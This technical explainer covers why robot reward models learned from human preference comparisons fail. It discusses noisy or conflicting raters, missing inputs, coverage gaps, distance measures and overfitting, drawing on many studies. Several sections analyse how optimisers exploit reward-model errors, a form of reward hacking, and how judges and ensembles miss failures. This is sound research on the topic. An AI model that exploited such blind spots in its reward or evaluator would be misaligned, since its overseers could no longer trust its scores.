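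The way engineers select pairs can therefore create ambiguity. In one common method, they train several reward models and ask people about the pairs on which the models disagree most, but those pairs are often close. In a test on the hammer task with a simulated teacher that skipped close pairs, the teacher could judge only 13% of the pairs chosen this way, compared with 50% for a plain baseline.

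CLARIFY instead learns a map of behaviours. Training moves two clips further apart on the map if the rater could choose between them, and closer together if not. The method then favours pairs at distances where clear choices have been common. On the hammer task, this raised the share of clear pairs to 63%.

Mu and colleagues also tried the method with human raters on the walking task, using 100 judgements per training run and three seeds:

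| Method of choosing pairs | Pairs people could judge | Correct when they did | Walker's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest disagreement between reward models | 53% | 67% | 266 |
| CLARIFY | 63% | 87% | 421 |

This is encouraging, though a policy trained on the true reward scored 830 in the experiments with the simulated teacher. Clear votes don't guarantee a good policy. That teacher never chose the wrong clip, yet CLARIFY's hammer policy succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained on the true reward. Something other than wrong votes must explain most of that gap.

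Choosing only the pairs most likely to be clear can also lower performance. When Mu and colleagues did this, success on the dial task fell from 78% to 61%. They suspect the selected pairs were too similar to one another.

Close calls can even be informative. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example, which I simplify with smaller numbers. A robot can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble that is equally likely to win a prize or lose 1.

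The gamble is worth taking on average if the prize is 1.1 but not if it is 0.9. In both cases, a rater who never errs ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing, so nobody can tell from the votes which prize is on offer. A rater who follows the Bradley–Terry formula prefers winning to the safe option 75% of the time with the larger prize and 71% with the smaller one. Removing every inconsistent vote would therefore also remove evidence about how much better one outcome is than another.

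### Slips, and errors that resemble them

Tien and colleagues tested four kinds of imperfect simulated rater, one at a time:

- **Stochastic:** the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so most errors fall on close pairs.
- **Myopic:** the rater gives later moments more weight. Each step back in time counts 1% less, so in a clip of 200 steps the first counts about 14% as much as the last.
- **Skip:** the rater gives no answer when both clips are poor.
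- **Mistakes:** the rater reverses 10% of votes at random.

Only the last of these raters makes purely random mistakes. The stochastic rater has trouble with near-ties, the myopic rater consistently applies a different criterion, and the skipping rater makes no errors but leaves a coverage gap.

The reward models trained on votes from the stochastic and skipping raters were at least as accurate on test pairs as one trained on perfect votes, but the resulting policies were far worse. The stochastic rater got fewer than 3% of votes wrong. Training the reward model on more of this rater's votes seemed to make the policy worse, although the share of errors stayed about the same. If the errors had averaged out, more votes should have helped, so the errors were probably worsening some other weakness in the reward model. Tien and colleagues found, for example, that noise did more harm when the reward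 model also received irrelevant inputs.

*PrefMoE* took real votes from a crowd of 100 people, reversed a further 10%, 20% or 30% of them, and trained simulated walking and running robots from fixed recordings. With a single reward model, the average score fell from 77.4 to 57.0, or about 6.8 points for each extra 10% of votes reversed. Randomly reversing 30% of votes shrinks every preference margin to 40% of its original size, so it is plausible that the policies got worse but kept much of their skill.

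They also tested a filter that ignores or temporarily reverses votes that its reward models strongly contradict. Its score fell by only about 2.5 points per step. With an extra 20% of votes reversed, it overtook the single model, and with 30% it led by 59.8 to 57.0. But on manipulation tasks with the raters' original votes, the filter made almost no difference. Policies succeeded 62.5% of the time with it and 62.7% of the time with a simple reward model and no filter. The researchers think it was discarding honest votes on close pairs. The filter helped with artificial slips but not with the original votes, which suggests that slips weren't the main problem.

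### Raters who want different things

Each of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees put either safety or efficiency first, so they could easily disagree about a clip in which the robot works fast but has a small collision. One person's criteria can also change. One interviewee at first treated a knocked-over can as a serious fault because he assumed that the robot could no longer pick it up. After he saw a robot pick one up, he gave collisions less weight. His later votes might contradict his earlier ones even if none of them was a mistake.

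*PrefMoE* tests how much a mixture of criteria matters by drawing votes on the same number of comparisons from groups of 10, 25, 50 or 100 people. A single reward model got steadily worse as the group grew. The paper's own method, which combines four reward models and adjusts the weight of each to suit the clip, was almost unaffected. The two methods scored about the same with 10 people, but with 100 the combined model scored 84.3 and the single model 77.4.

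This is fairly good evidence that differences between raters caused some of the decline. A larger group isn't necessarily more careless, so careless mistakes alone would not explain the decline. However, Mu and colleagues avoided this family of walking and running tests because policies trained on its recordings can score well even with a wrong reward. The results may therefore understate the harm from conflicting votes.

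Combining reward models doesn't settle conflicts between raters. The weights depend on the clip, not on who judged it, so the combined model gives each clip one score even if 60 people prefer the fast clip and 40 prefer the gentle one. Someone must decide which criterion the robot should follow, or ask raters about speed and gentleness separately.

### Information that never reaches the reward model

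A missing input can make a reward model fail even when the raters make no errors. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the votes were error-free and depended on whether the food reached the mouth. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when its reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it could not. Without that information, the reward model was fitted to the votes using other inputs, and it gave too much weight to the spoon's position, a joint angle and two parts of the arm's action.

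The exact size of the effect is uncertain, because a fully informed feeding robot succeeded only 60.3% of the time in the main experiment, but 4.0% is far below either figure.

This problem may be easier to detect than the others. Even on the recordings used for training, the reward model without food information was about four times as far from the true reward as the one with it. Engineers can look for pairs on which raters firmly agree but the reward model still predicts an even split, then check whether the raters saw something missing from the model's inputs.

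### What raters are judging

The Bradley–Terry reward model assumes that raters add up the reward within each clip. Knox and colleagues argue that people instead judge how far the robot's choices fell short of the best available ones. They call this shortfall regret. When actions have predictable results, it is

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[R + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

where $R$ is the total reward in the clip and $V^*(s)$ is the most reward that a robot could still collect from situation $s$.

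Suppose every step costs 1 point and a robot starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward formula predicts an even split. The regret of the first clip is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0, and that of the second is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The same kind of formula, with regret in place of summed reward, predicts that 98% of raters will choose the first clip, which seems much more realistic.

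If people do judge by regret, their votes can look inconsistent under a reward model whose formula treats them as adding up rewards. Anyone diagnosing the failure would then blame the raters for an error in the formula.

Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 preferences from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid. The regret formula predicted these preferences slightly better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62. Neither formula predicted individual preferences well, as guessing gives a loss of 0.69. Both led to near-optimal policies when trained on about 180 preferences or more, but regret did so more often with smaller samples.

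Regret also requires more of the rater, who must recognise good decisions in an unfamiliar task. It is harder to compute too, because $V^*$ depends on the reward that the model is still learning.

Another option is to change how people judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught raters to judge by either summed reward or regret, with ten people in each group. Both groups moved significantly towards the method they were taught. Training in regret led to better learned rewards, but training in summed reward led to worse ones. The researchers attribute the worse rewards to the summed-reward formula's inability to fully determine the reward.

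Rewording the question had smaller effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved people significantly towards summed reward, but asking which path reflected better decision-making did not move them significantly towards regret. These were small studies in grid worlds, so they are weak evidence about the best wording for robot videos. Still, a clearer question takes almost no effort to try, and a vague one such as "Which do you prefer?" leaves raters to choose their own criterion.

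Raters may also consider what the robot is capable of. A short route along a cliff is a good choice only for a precise driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, showed some people a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting and crashing. Everyone then chose between faster and more cautious driving, both legal. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more often than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no video. The analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

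In a separate grid-world simulation, policies generally did best when the simulated rater's belief about the robot's precision was correct. But when the robot moved at random 10% of the time, a rater who assumed perfect control produced a better policy than one who knew the true rate.

These beliefs could matter when raters work throughout training. Someone who has just watched an early, clumsy policy might choose the cautious clip, then choose the faster one a week later, after the robot has improved. Recording the date of each vote and which policies the rater had already seen would help engineers tell this change from carelessness.

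## When are missing behaviours the cause?

Raters can agree on every pair and still leave part of the reward undetermined, because they judge only the behaviours that engineers show them. Almost none of the feeding robot's comparisons involved a spoon behind the patient's head. The reward model still scored those positions, because a neural network outputs a score for any input.

A large number of comparisons can make coverage look better than it is. Tien and colleagues made their 52,326 comparisons from only 324 recordings. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would be absent from 324 recordings about 72% of the time.

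### How a rare behaviour becomes the optimum

Suppose a robot puts cups on a shelf. In 1,000 typical attempts, it places the cup 600 times, leaves it on the table 399 times and throws it once. The training recordings happened to include no throws, and the reward model has learned to favour fast movement towards the shelf:

| Behaviour | Attempts in 1,000 | True value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
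| Places the cup | 600 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Leaves it on the table | 399 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Throws it | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |

The average error over these attempts is 1.2/1,000, or 0.0012. The reward model also ranks 99.6% of pairs correctly, excluding ties, because it misranks only pairs that include the throw. But if an optimiser finds the throw, the new policy will repeat it on every attempt, and the average error on that policy's behaviour will be 1.2, a thousand times higher.

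### What a low average error guarantees

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, worked out when this can happen. Let $D(s,a)$ be the share of the data in which the robot takes action $a$ in situation $s$. The average error of a learned reward $\hat R$, as a fraction of the range of the true reward $R$, is at most $\varepsilon$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\left[\frac{|\hat R(s,a)-R(s,a)|}{\text{range}\,R}\right]\le\varepsilon$$

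The optimiser then finds a policy $\hat\pi$ that maximises $\hat R$. Its regret compares its true total reward $J(\hat\pi)$ with that of the best and worst possible policies:

$$\text{Reg}(\hat\pi)=\frac{\max J-J(\hat\pi)}{\max J-\min J}$$

Regret ranges from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call the data distribution safe, for a given $\varepsilon$ and regret limit $L$, if every reward model with an average error of at most $\varepsilon$ leads to a policy with regret below $L$.

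Their positive result requires that $D$ give every situation–action pair some probability, however small. For any limit $L$ above 0, there is then an $\varepsilon$ small enough to make the distribution safe. It is sufficient that

$$\varepsilon<\frac{1-\gamma}{\sqrt2}\cdot\frac{\text{range}\,J}{\text{range}\,R}\cdot\min_{s,a}D(s,a)\cdot L$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which each further step into the future discounts a reward.

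The negative result is that, for a fixed $\varepsilon$, the data distribution is unsafe if some policy has a regret of at least $L$ and the situation–action pairs it visits together make up less than $\varepsilon$ of the data. A learned reward could match the true reward everywhere except on those pairs, where it takes the maximum value. Its average error, as a fraction of the reward's range, would be below $\varepsilon$, because it is wrong on less than $\varepsilon$ of the data and never by more than the full range. The bad policy would be optimal under this learned reward because it would collect the maximum at every step.

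The cup robot makes a single decision, so $\gamma$ is effectively 0. With $L=1$, the formula guarantees that throwing is not optimal if the average error is below about 0.0007. Throwing ties with placing at an error of 0.001, which is $\sqrt2$ times as large. Fluri and colleagues prove that their bound is never too strict by more than this factor.

The bound is hard to meet in practice. The product of the first two fractions is at most 0.71, so the permitted error is smaller than the share of data for the rarest situation–action pair. If a task has a million such pairs, the rarest has at most a millionth of the data. Keeping regret below 0.1 would then need an average error below 0.00000007, which is too small to confirm with any realistic test set.

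No dataset is safe for a task with at least $1/\varepsilon$ bad policies that visit entirely different situation–action pairs, because the data cannot cover them all well enough. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, a hundred such policies are enough. Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that can give a harmful answer in many different styles. The condition is probably harder to meet for a robot, because its failed attempts often begin with the same movements.

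### Does a penalty close the gap?

Many systems penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, and Fluri and colleagues prove a similar pair of results for them. If the data cover everything, the average error is small enough, and the starting policy was not already optimal under the penalised true reward, the trained policy will have less regret than the starting policy. This guarantee is weaker than the previous one because the improved policy may still be poor.

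For any fixed error and penalty strength, the data distribution is still unsafe if the worst policy's behaviour is rare enough in it. The penalty lowers the threshold from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/(1+C)$, where $C$ depends on the task and the penalty, so the behaviour must be rarer than without a penalty. A separate theorem covers single decisions with Bradley–Terry comparisons and a KL penalty. In that setting, the danger arises if, in every situation, the starting policy takes some bad action with low enough probability.

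Rarity makes a penalised system less safe, even though the penalty resists rare behaviour most strongly. Suppose the penalty strength $\tau$ in the KL formula is 1, throwing is worth 0, and everything else is worth 1 and is scored correctly. For throwing to grow from one attempt in 1,000 to half of all attempts, it must score 6.9 points above the rest, which adds about 0.008 to the average error. If it starts at one in a million, it must score 13.8 points above the rest, but this adds only about 0.000015, because the required error roughly doubles while its weight in the average falls a thousandfold.

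These are worst-case results. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri points out that one badly behaved reward model is enough to make a distribution count as unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Deep learning often does better than the worst case, and he leaves open how many real failures the theorem explains. So an engineer can't conclude from the theorem that a coverage gap caused a particular failure, but also can't rule one out just because the average error is low.

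### EPIC: a distance that depends on where you look

In a simulator, engineers can compare the learned reward with the true one without training a policy. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced a distance for this, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison).

Two rewards can differ without changing which policy is best. One might be twice the other, for instance, or add a bonus for entering a situation and take it back on leaving. EPIC first removes bonuses of this second kind, known as potential shaping. For a step from situation $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$, it replaces the reward with

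$$C(R)(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S')-R(s,A,S')-\gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

where $S$, $A$ and $S'$ are situations and actions drawn independently at random. It then computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of steps, called the coverage distribution, and converts it into a distance:

$$D_{\text{EPIC}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposites.

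A simplified feeding robot illustrates how much the coverage distribution matters. Suppose the true reward is $-|d|$ and the learned reward is $-d$, where $d$ is the spoon's signed distance from the mouth. If the reward depends only on where the spoon ends up, the first stage just subtracts a constant, so the distances are easy to calculate:

| Spoon positions in the comparison (cm) | Correlation | EPIC distance |
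|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20 (in front) | 1 | 0 |
| −20, −10, 0, 10, 20 (both sides) | 0 | 0.71 |
| −20, −10, 0 (behind) | −1 | 1 |

The rewards are the same in all three rows, and only the choice of positions differs.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much worse the learned reward's best policy can be than the true reward's best policy. But their bound is multiplied by a number $K$, which must be large enough that $K$ times the probability of any step under the coverage distribution is at least the probability that either policy takes that step. If the learned reward's best policy often takes steps that are very rare in the coverage distribution, $K$ becomes enormous and the guarantee becomes weak.

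Tien and colleagues measured EPIC distances for the feeding task on two sets of data. One reward model had learned from error-free votes and the other from a simulated rater who sometimes erred on close pairs:

| Votes | Distance from true reward on training data | Distance on data from the optimised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Error-free | 0.165 | 0.130 |

The reward learned from noisy votes looked closer to the true reward on the training data but further from it on the policy's data. The differences are small, corresponding to correlations between about 0.95 and 0.97, averaged over three seeds in one task.

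A second comparison by Tien and colleagues is more striking. On the training data, a larger reward model was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (a distance of 0.210 compared with 0.233), but on the policy's data it was further away (0.707 compared with 0.598). The larger model's correlation with the true reward fell from about 0.91 on the training data to zero on the policy's data.

The same pair of measurements can help separate a coverage gap from a missing input. A coverage gap should leave the reward model accurate where there were plenty of comparisons. When the feeding robot's reward model had no information about the food, it was wrong almost everywhere, with a distance from the true reward of 0.684 on the training data and 0.699 on the policy's data.

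EPIC has its own coverage problem. Its first stage draws the two situations independently, so the learned reward may have to score impossible steps, such as a spoon jumping from the table to behind the head. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that these steps lie outside the reward model's training data, so the scores can be inaccurate. EPIC also gives no lower limit on regret, so a large distance doesn't prove that the policy will be bad. *STARC*, a later family of distances, bounds worst-case regret both above and below.

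### Reward models that have seen few failures

Evidence from physical robots is harder to interpret because nobody knows the true reward. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), a different team from Tien's, used human scores instead in *Position*. Their videos came from RoboArena, where evaluators run several policies on the same task and score each attempt from 0 to 100. They tested three reward models: ReWind, trained on expert recordings and altered copies of them; GVL, which prompts a general-purpose model, here GPT-5; and Dopamine, a vision-language model trained further to estimate progress.

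Reward models were tested on how often they ranked two attempts in the same order as human scores. Accuracy was 0.72 to 0.77 for picking up and placing objects, in the low to mid 0.6s for pouring and reorienting objects, and 0.52 to 0.62 for using tools. Guessing would give 0.50. In a separate video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been instructed to avoid. All three models' scores kept rising during the collision.

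Tian and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortage of failure data. Failures take robot time to collect and can damage hardware, and researchers often filter them out of datasets because robots trained by imitation need good examples. This is plausible, and the team also found that showing GVL real failures improved its agreement with people. But that doesn't establish why accuracy fell from simple tasks to complex ones, which could have happened for other reasons:

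- Tool use may be rare in the training data even as a success.
- Attempts at hard tasks may be closer in quality. The test counted every pair with different human scores, even if they differed by one point.
- The cameras may hide the details that matter, such as how firmly the robot holds a marker.
- The test added up the rewards for all frames, so a slow, clumsy attempt could collect a higher total just by lasting longer.

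A cleaner test would train the same reward model with and without failures on each kind of task, keeping the amount of data equal.

Other 2026 results suggest that failure data help but are not enough. *FLORA* (2026) describes a reward model whose progress estimates followed the order of frames in successful videos almost perfectly, with correlations of 98.9 and 99.6 out of 100. The model detected only 53.3% of failure steps, though no rival exceeded 11.7%, and it wrongly flagged about 11% of normal steps. If one step in 20 were a failure, about four in five of the steps it flagged would be normal.

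*FailBench* (2026) compared six general-purpose models with five detectors built to judge whether a robot succeeded or failed. Every detector scored below all the general-purpose models except the smallest, and two detectors labelled almost every video a failure. A model trained on robot failures can apparently still judge them badly.

The kinds of failure in the data may also matter. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports that vision-language models notice dropped objects far more often than misplaced ones. One model trained on failures and recoveries detected lost progress comparatively well, but still missed most cases in which a robot undid something it had achieved. What kind of label each type of failure needs is an open question, according to the survey. A thousand videos of dropped cups might therefore do little to correct a reward model that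 overrates putting cups on the wrong shelf.

### When a better policy leaves harder failures

The failures that a reward model has to recognise can change during training. Guan, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (October 2026), using a simulated arm that places a cube in a tray. A vision-language model judged each attempt from one final image, taken by a low camera in front of the tray. This judge had not learned from comparisons but, like a reward model, it scored what the robot had done.

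The main failure was a hover, in which the gripper still held the cube above the tray floor. The policy was a scripted controller with adjustable settings, such as how low to carry the cube and whether to release it. In each round, it made 100 attempts, and the researchers refitted the settings to the attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. The judge's verdicts had no effect on training.

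| Average over 20 seeds, rounds 1–5 | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that succeeded | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that ended in a hover | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Attempts that ended in an accepted hover | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| Hovers below the tray's rim | 31.3% | 52.6% |

The robot got much better, and the judge missed fewer hovers in total. But the share of the remaining hovers that the judge missed rose by 18.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 9.7 to 28.1).

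The judge did not change. It accepted 86% of hovers below the rim before training and 90% after, and for higher hovers the rates were 6% and 5%. With its original rate at each height, the new mixture of heights alone would have raised its overall acceptance rate from 31% to about 48%. Guan and colleagues call this coverage shift.

They also tested the effect of height directly. In 40 scenes, the robot held the cube at two heights above the rim and two below it, with two sideways positions for each. The judge accepted 0 of the 160 hovers above the rim and 148 of the 160 below it. An earlier diagnostic test had included only the higher hovers, so it had found no blind spot for this camera.

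The shift was not an optimisation exploit, although the judge wrongly passed a growing share of the policy's remaining failures. An exploit becomes more frequent because training rewards it, and this training used only the simulator's record of success. Hovers below the rim also became rarer, falling from 499 to 91 in 10,000 attempts, and their share of all hovers rose only because the higher ones declined faster. If engineers had used the judge as the reward, the same blind spot could have become an exploit. In a separate experiment, the judge did select the training data, and the effect of its errors, measured with a permutation control, varied widely between settings.

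Some of the shift came from the controller's design. When the researchers refitted the settings to all attempts, good and bad, the judge's acceptance of hovers still rose to 41.4%, so selecting successes accounted for less than half of the increase. The controller also used the same height setting whether or not it released the cube, so learning to release lower probably made it hover lower too. The software capped the chance of release at 98%, which may be why hovers settled near 2%. A neural policy might behave differently. The result comes from one judge, one task and one camera, so it is good evidence that such a shift can occur but little evidence of how common it is.

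### Signs of a gap

A natural first check is whether the failed policy's behaviour differs greatly from everything in the comparisons. Tien and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish moments in the reward model's training data from those produced by the finished policy, then used its outputs to estimate the KL divergence between the two. For the feeding robot, the estimate was 4.7 when the reward model could observe the food and 45.7 when it could not.

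That second figure could mislead, because the large distance resulted from the original fault, a missing input. A good policy can also be far from the recordings. If most of them came from a clumsy robot, a skilled one would look unfamiliar. With a larger reward model, the feeding robot's distance rose from 4.7 to 9.9, yet its performance improved. A short distance doesn't rule out a problem either. In Guan and colleagues' probe, the lowest hover above the rim was only about a centimetre higher than the highest one below it.

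Engineers can also train several reward models in the same way and look for behaviours they score differently. The models should agree wherever the data determine the score, but elsewhere small random differences in training can lead to different scores. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) tested this on text. They used five models trained on separate data and treated an AI model's answers as correct. Accuracy fell from 92.0% on the tenth of comparisons with the least disagreement to 59.4% on the tenth with the most.

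Disagreement is therefore a useful but moderate signal. A randomly chosen error had more disagreement than a randomly chosen correct answer 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Based on the error rates that Formenti and colleagues report, the tenth of cases with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of all errors. Disagreement can also come from near-ties, as Mu and colleagues found with robot clips, so it helps to ask raters whether they can judge the pair. If they choose easily and consistently, a coverage gap becomes more likely.

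The more serious problem is an error that all the models share. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each model's error into a shared part $c$ and an individual part $u$. For $J$ models with independent parts,

$$\text{Var}(\text{average error})=\text{Var}(c)+\frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\text{Var}(u)$$

The second formula does not include the shared part. If five models have a shared variance of 1 and an individual variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of their average error is 1.02. If they have no shared error and an individual variance of 1, their disagreement is ten times higher, at 0.8, but the variance of their average error is only 0.2. Afrin and Shihab prove that analysing the models' own scores cannot reveal the shared part without outside information or further assumptions.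 Five reward models for the feeding robot might all learn the signed distance, since it is simpler than the absolute one, and all give their highest scores when the spoon is behind the head.

If engineers know the true outcomes, they can check whether the reward model's errors are concentrated in one region. They group the attempts by what the robot did, such as the height of the cube, and calculate the model's error in each group. Guan and colleagues found the problem below the rim this way, but the method depends on someone choosing the right groups. Sorting only by type of failure would have put all the hovers in one group, whatever their height.

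Small groups are also unreliable. Each seed in the trained condition had between 4 and 15 hovers, and a judge that accepts half of all hovers would accept all or none of a group of four about one time in eight.

Even a large, well-measured concentration of errors need not come from missing data. When Guan and colleagues showed the judge the same 160 low hovers from other angles, it accepted none from directly above, 16 from the side and all 160 from an oblique angle, so its verdict depended heavily on the camera angle. But rejecting every hover from above doesn't show that it detected the gap, because the robot's hand often covers the cube in that view. More training examples from the front camera might have helped a little, but if the rim hides the gap under the cube, a second camera with a clear view of the gap would probably help more.

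## When has the reward model or the policy overfitted?

Overfitting, unlike a coverage gap, causes errors on new examples of behaviours that the comparisons include. Suppose most of the good attempts in a small set of recordings happen to start with the cup on the left. A reward model that learns to give higher scores to attempts with that starting position will predict its training votes well but new votes less well.

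A policy can overfit too, by memorising the scenes it trained in. A reward model can also work for the policy trained alongside it but fail when used to train a new one. People call all of these "overfitting", but each problem needs a different test and repair.

### Comparing training votes with fresh votes

To test a reward model for overfitting, engineers measure the share of pairs it ranks correctly in its training data and in new comparisons collected with the same methods for producing recordings, choosing pairs and recruiting raters. A much lower share on the new pairs indicates overfitting.

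Low accuracy on fresh pairs does not by itself show that a reward model has overfitted. If raters reverse 10% of their votes at random, even a perfect reward model will agree with only 90% of new ones. If accuracy is low on the training pairs as well, the model has failed to fit them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a robot reward model that learned from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards, and performed poorly. The model had stopped learning, rather than overfitted to the demonstrations. The gradient, which determines how much each training step changes the network, fell almost to zero as soon as the comparisons began.

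Tien and colleagues also ran their main experiment with fewer recordings, and always tested the reward models on separate ones:

| Task | Recordings | Comparisons | Training accuracy | Fresh accuracy | Robot's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeding | 40 | 780 | 97.6% | 89.1% | 5.7% |
| Feeding | 120 | 7,140 | 97.9% | 96.0% | 43.7% |
| Feeding | 324 | 52,326 | 98.7% | 97.6% | 60.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 40 | 780 | 97.4% | 86.9% | 0.0% |
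| Itch Scratching | 120 | 7,140 | 96.7% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| Itch Scratching | 324 | 52,326 | 95.4% | 92.8% | 1.3% |

With 40 recordings, both reward models had clearly overfitted. For the itch-scratching robot, more data reduced the gap from 10.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the robot still almost never succeeded. Overfitting therefore can't be the main reason for its failure.

The feeding robot's results are harder to interpret. Its success rate rose tenfold as the gap closed, which could mean that overfitting had caused many of the earlier failures. But 324 recordings also show more kinds of behaviour than 40 do, so the extra data may have helped by narrowing a coverage gap.

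### How shared recordings hide overfitting

The fresh pairs must come from recordings that were not used in training. Suppose a reward model is just a list of scores, one for each of 40 recordings, with no information about what the robot did. Engineers hold out a random tenth of the 780 pairs and fit the scores to error-free votes on the rest. If recording A beat B and B beat C, the list will rank A above C even if that pair was held out.

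The training pairs determine the order of all but about 6% of the held-out pairs, and those are mostly neighbours in the ranking. With random guesses for that 6%, the list would get about 97% of the test pairs right. On new recordings every answer would be a guess, so its accuracy would be 50%. A neural network that recognises recordings by their lighting or background could also have a test accuracy that is partly inflated in this way.

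Short clips make this worse because they overlap. *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) trained reward models to guide simulated robots and held out 10% of the comparison pairs for testing. The data for opening a drawer came from about 110 episodes of 150 steps, or 16,500 steps. The largest set of comparisons had 2,000 pairs of 50-step clips, or 200,000 steps, so each step appeared about twelve times on average. Unless the training and test pairs also came from separate episodes, the test accuracies could be too high.

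Randomly splitting recordings into training and held-out sets can also hide overfitting to a scene. If every attempt in one kitchen failed because the drawer was stuck, a reward model could learn to give low scores whenever it sees that kitchen's wallpaper. A random split would put recordings from the kitchen in both sets, so this shortcut would raise accuracy on both. Keeping all the kitchen's recordings in one set would expose the problem.

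A reward model trained on three people's votes may learn their quirks and still predict their votes accurately. It should also be tested on raters whose votes were all left out of training, to see whether it can predict other people's votes. Accuracy might drop only because the new raters have different criteria, so it helps to check how often the two groups agree with each other.

It is better to divide the recordings into training and test groups before collecting comparisons, and to ask for comparisons only within each group. If engineers collect votes on every pair first and then set aside a fifth of the recordings for testing, about 64% of the pairs lie entirely within the training group and 4% within the test group. The other 32% have one recording in each group and must be discarded to keep the groups separate.

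The test set also has to be large enough. Holding out a tenth of 300 comparisons leaves only 30 for testing, and if the true accuracy were 90%, the measured accuracy would typically be off by about 5 percentage points.

### Learning curves

Engineers can learn more by changing one thing at a time and plotting accuracy on both the training pairs and fresh pairs. If the model has overfitted, more recordings should raise its accuracy on fresh pairs and often lower its training accuracy a little, because a larger sample is harder to memorise. Stronger regularisation should have a similar effect. As training continues, the loss on fresh pairs should fall and then rise while the training loss keeps falling. The best point to stop training is where the loss on fresh pairs is lowest.

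Regularisation and early stopping are especially useful for diagnosis because they add no recordings. If either one improves both the policy and the reward model's accuracy on fresh comparisons, overfitting is a likely cause. If only the policy improves, the evidence is weaker, because these changes can also alter how the model scores unfamiliar behaviour.

In *Argumentative Reward Learning*, Ward, Belardinelli and Toni (2022) trained a reward model for a simulated maze on 100 human comparisons. It ranked 79.8% of test pairs correctly and gave high rewards for moving down near the start, so the policy just moved down. Ward et al. attributed this to overfitting. With 200 comparisons, test accuracy rose to 89.6%.

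Tien and colleagues found that, on their 40-recording datasets, larger reward models tended to produce worse policies. Larger models were also mostly less accurate on held-out pairs, as we would expect from ordinary overfitting.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) had only a few thousand pairs of clips, so they regularised the reward model by adding random noise to its inputs and penalising large outputs. They also adjusted the strength of regularisation during training.

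The evidence on when to stop training is less clear. In *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025) stopped training their reward model once the training loss had changed by less than 10% three times in a row. This limits how long the model can memorise its data, but training loss can't reveal overfitting because it is lowest when the model has memorised everything.

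They also varied how long a rival method trained. When it learned only from demonstrations, training for eight passes over the data instead of one lowered the average true return in all four tasks, though in one task the drop was within the margin of error. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average fell from 555 to 268. With comparisons added, there was no clear pattern. Overfitting plausibly explains the first result, but only accuracy on fresh data could confirm it.

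Plotting the loss as well as the accuracy is useful because accuracy depends only on which clip scored higher, while the optimiser also responds to how much higher. A model that ranks 97% of fresh pairs correctly has an average loss of 0.14 if it separates every pair by 3 points, and 0.30 if it separates them by 10. The loss is higher in the second case because the model is far too confident about its mistakes.

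### Why high accuracy doesn't rule out a coverage gap

High accuracy on test pairs properly separated from the training pairs is good evidence against ordinary overfitting but hardly any evidence against a coverage gap, and this is the main difference between the two causes. The test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so they lack the same behaviours. If no recording shows a spoon behind a patient's head, no test pair will show one either.

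Bakshi and Bose measured both kinds of accuracy. At every step, their robots' planner generates 256 variations on a sensible plan, scores them with the reward model, and acts on an average that gives more weight to high-scoring variations. For the drawer task, a reward model trained on 500 simulated votes ranked 88% of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's 256 candidates had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns.

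The reverse also happened with a one-legged hopping robot. The step-by-step correlation between the reward model's scores and the true reward was just 0.08 on the labelled data, but the correlation was 0.66 on the planner's candidates.

One possible explanation for the drawer result is a coverage gap, since the candidates may include movements that the recordings lack. Another is that the candidates are too alike for the reward model to rank. They were all variations on one plan, while the recordings ranged from careful attempts to very noisy ones, which are easy to tell apart. A reward model could therefore rank the recordings quite well and still be unable to rank the candidates.

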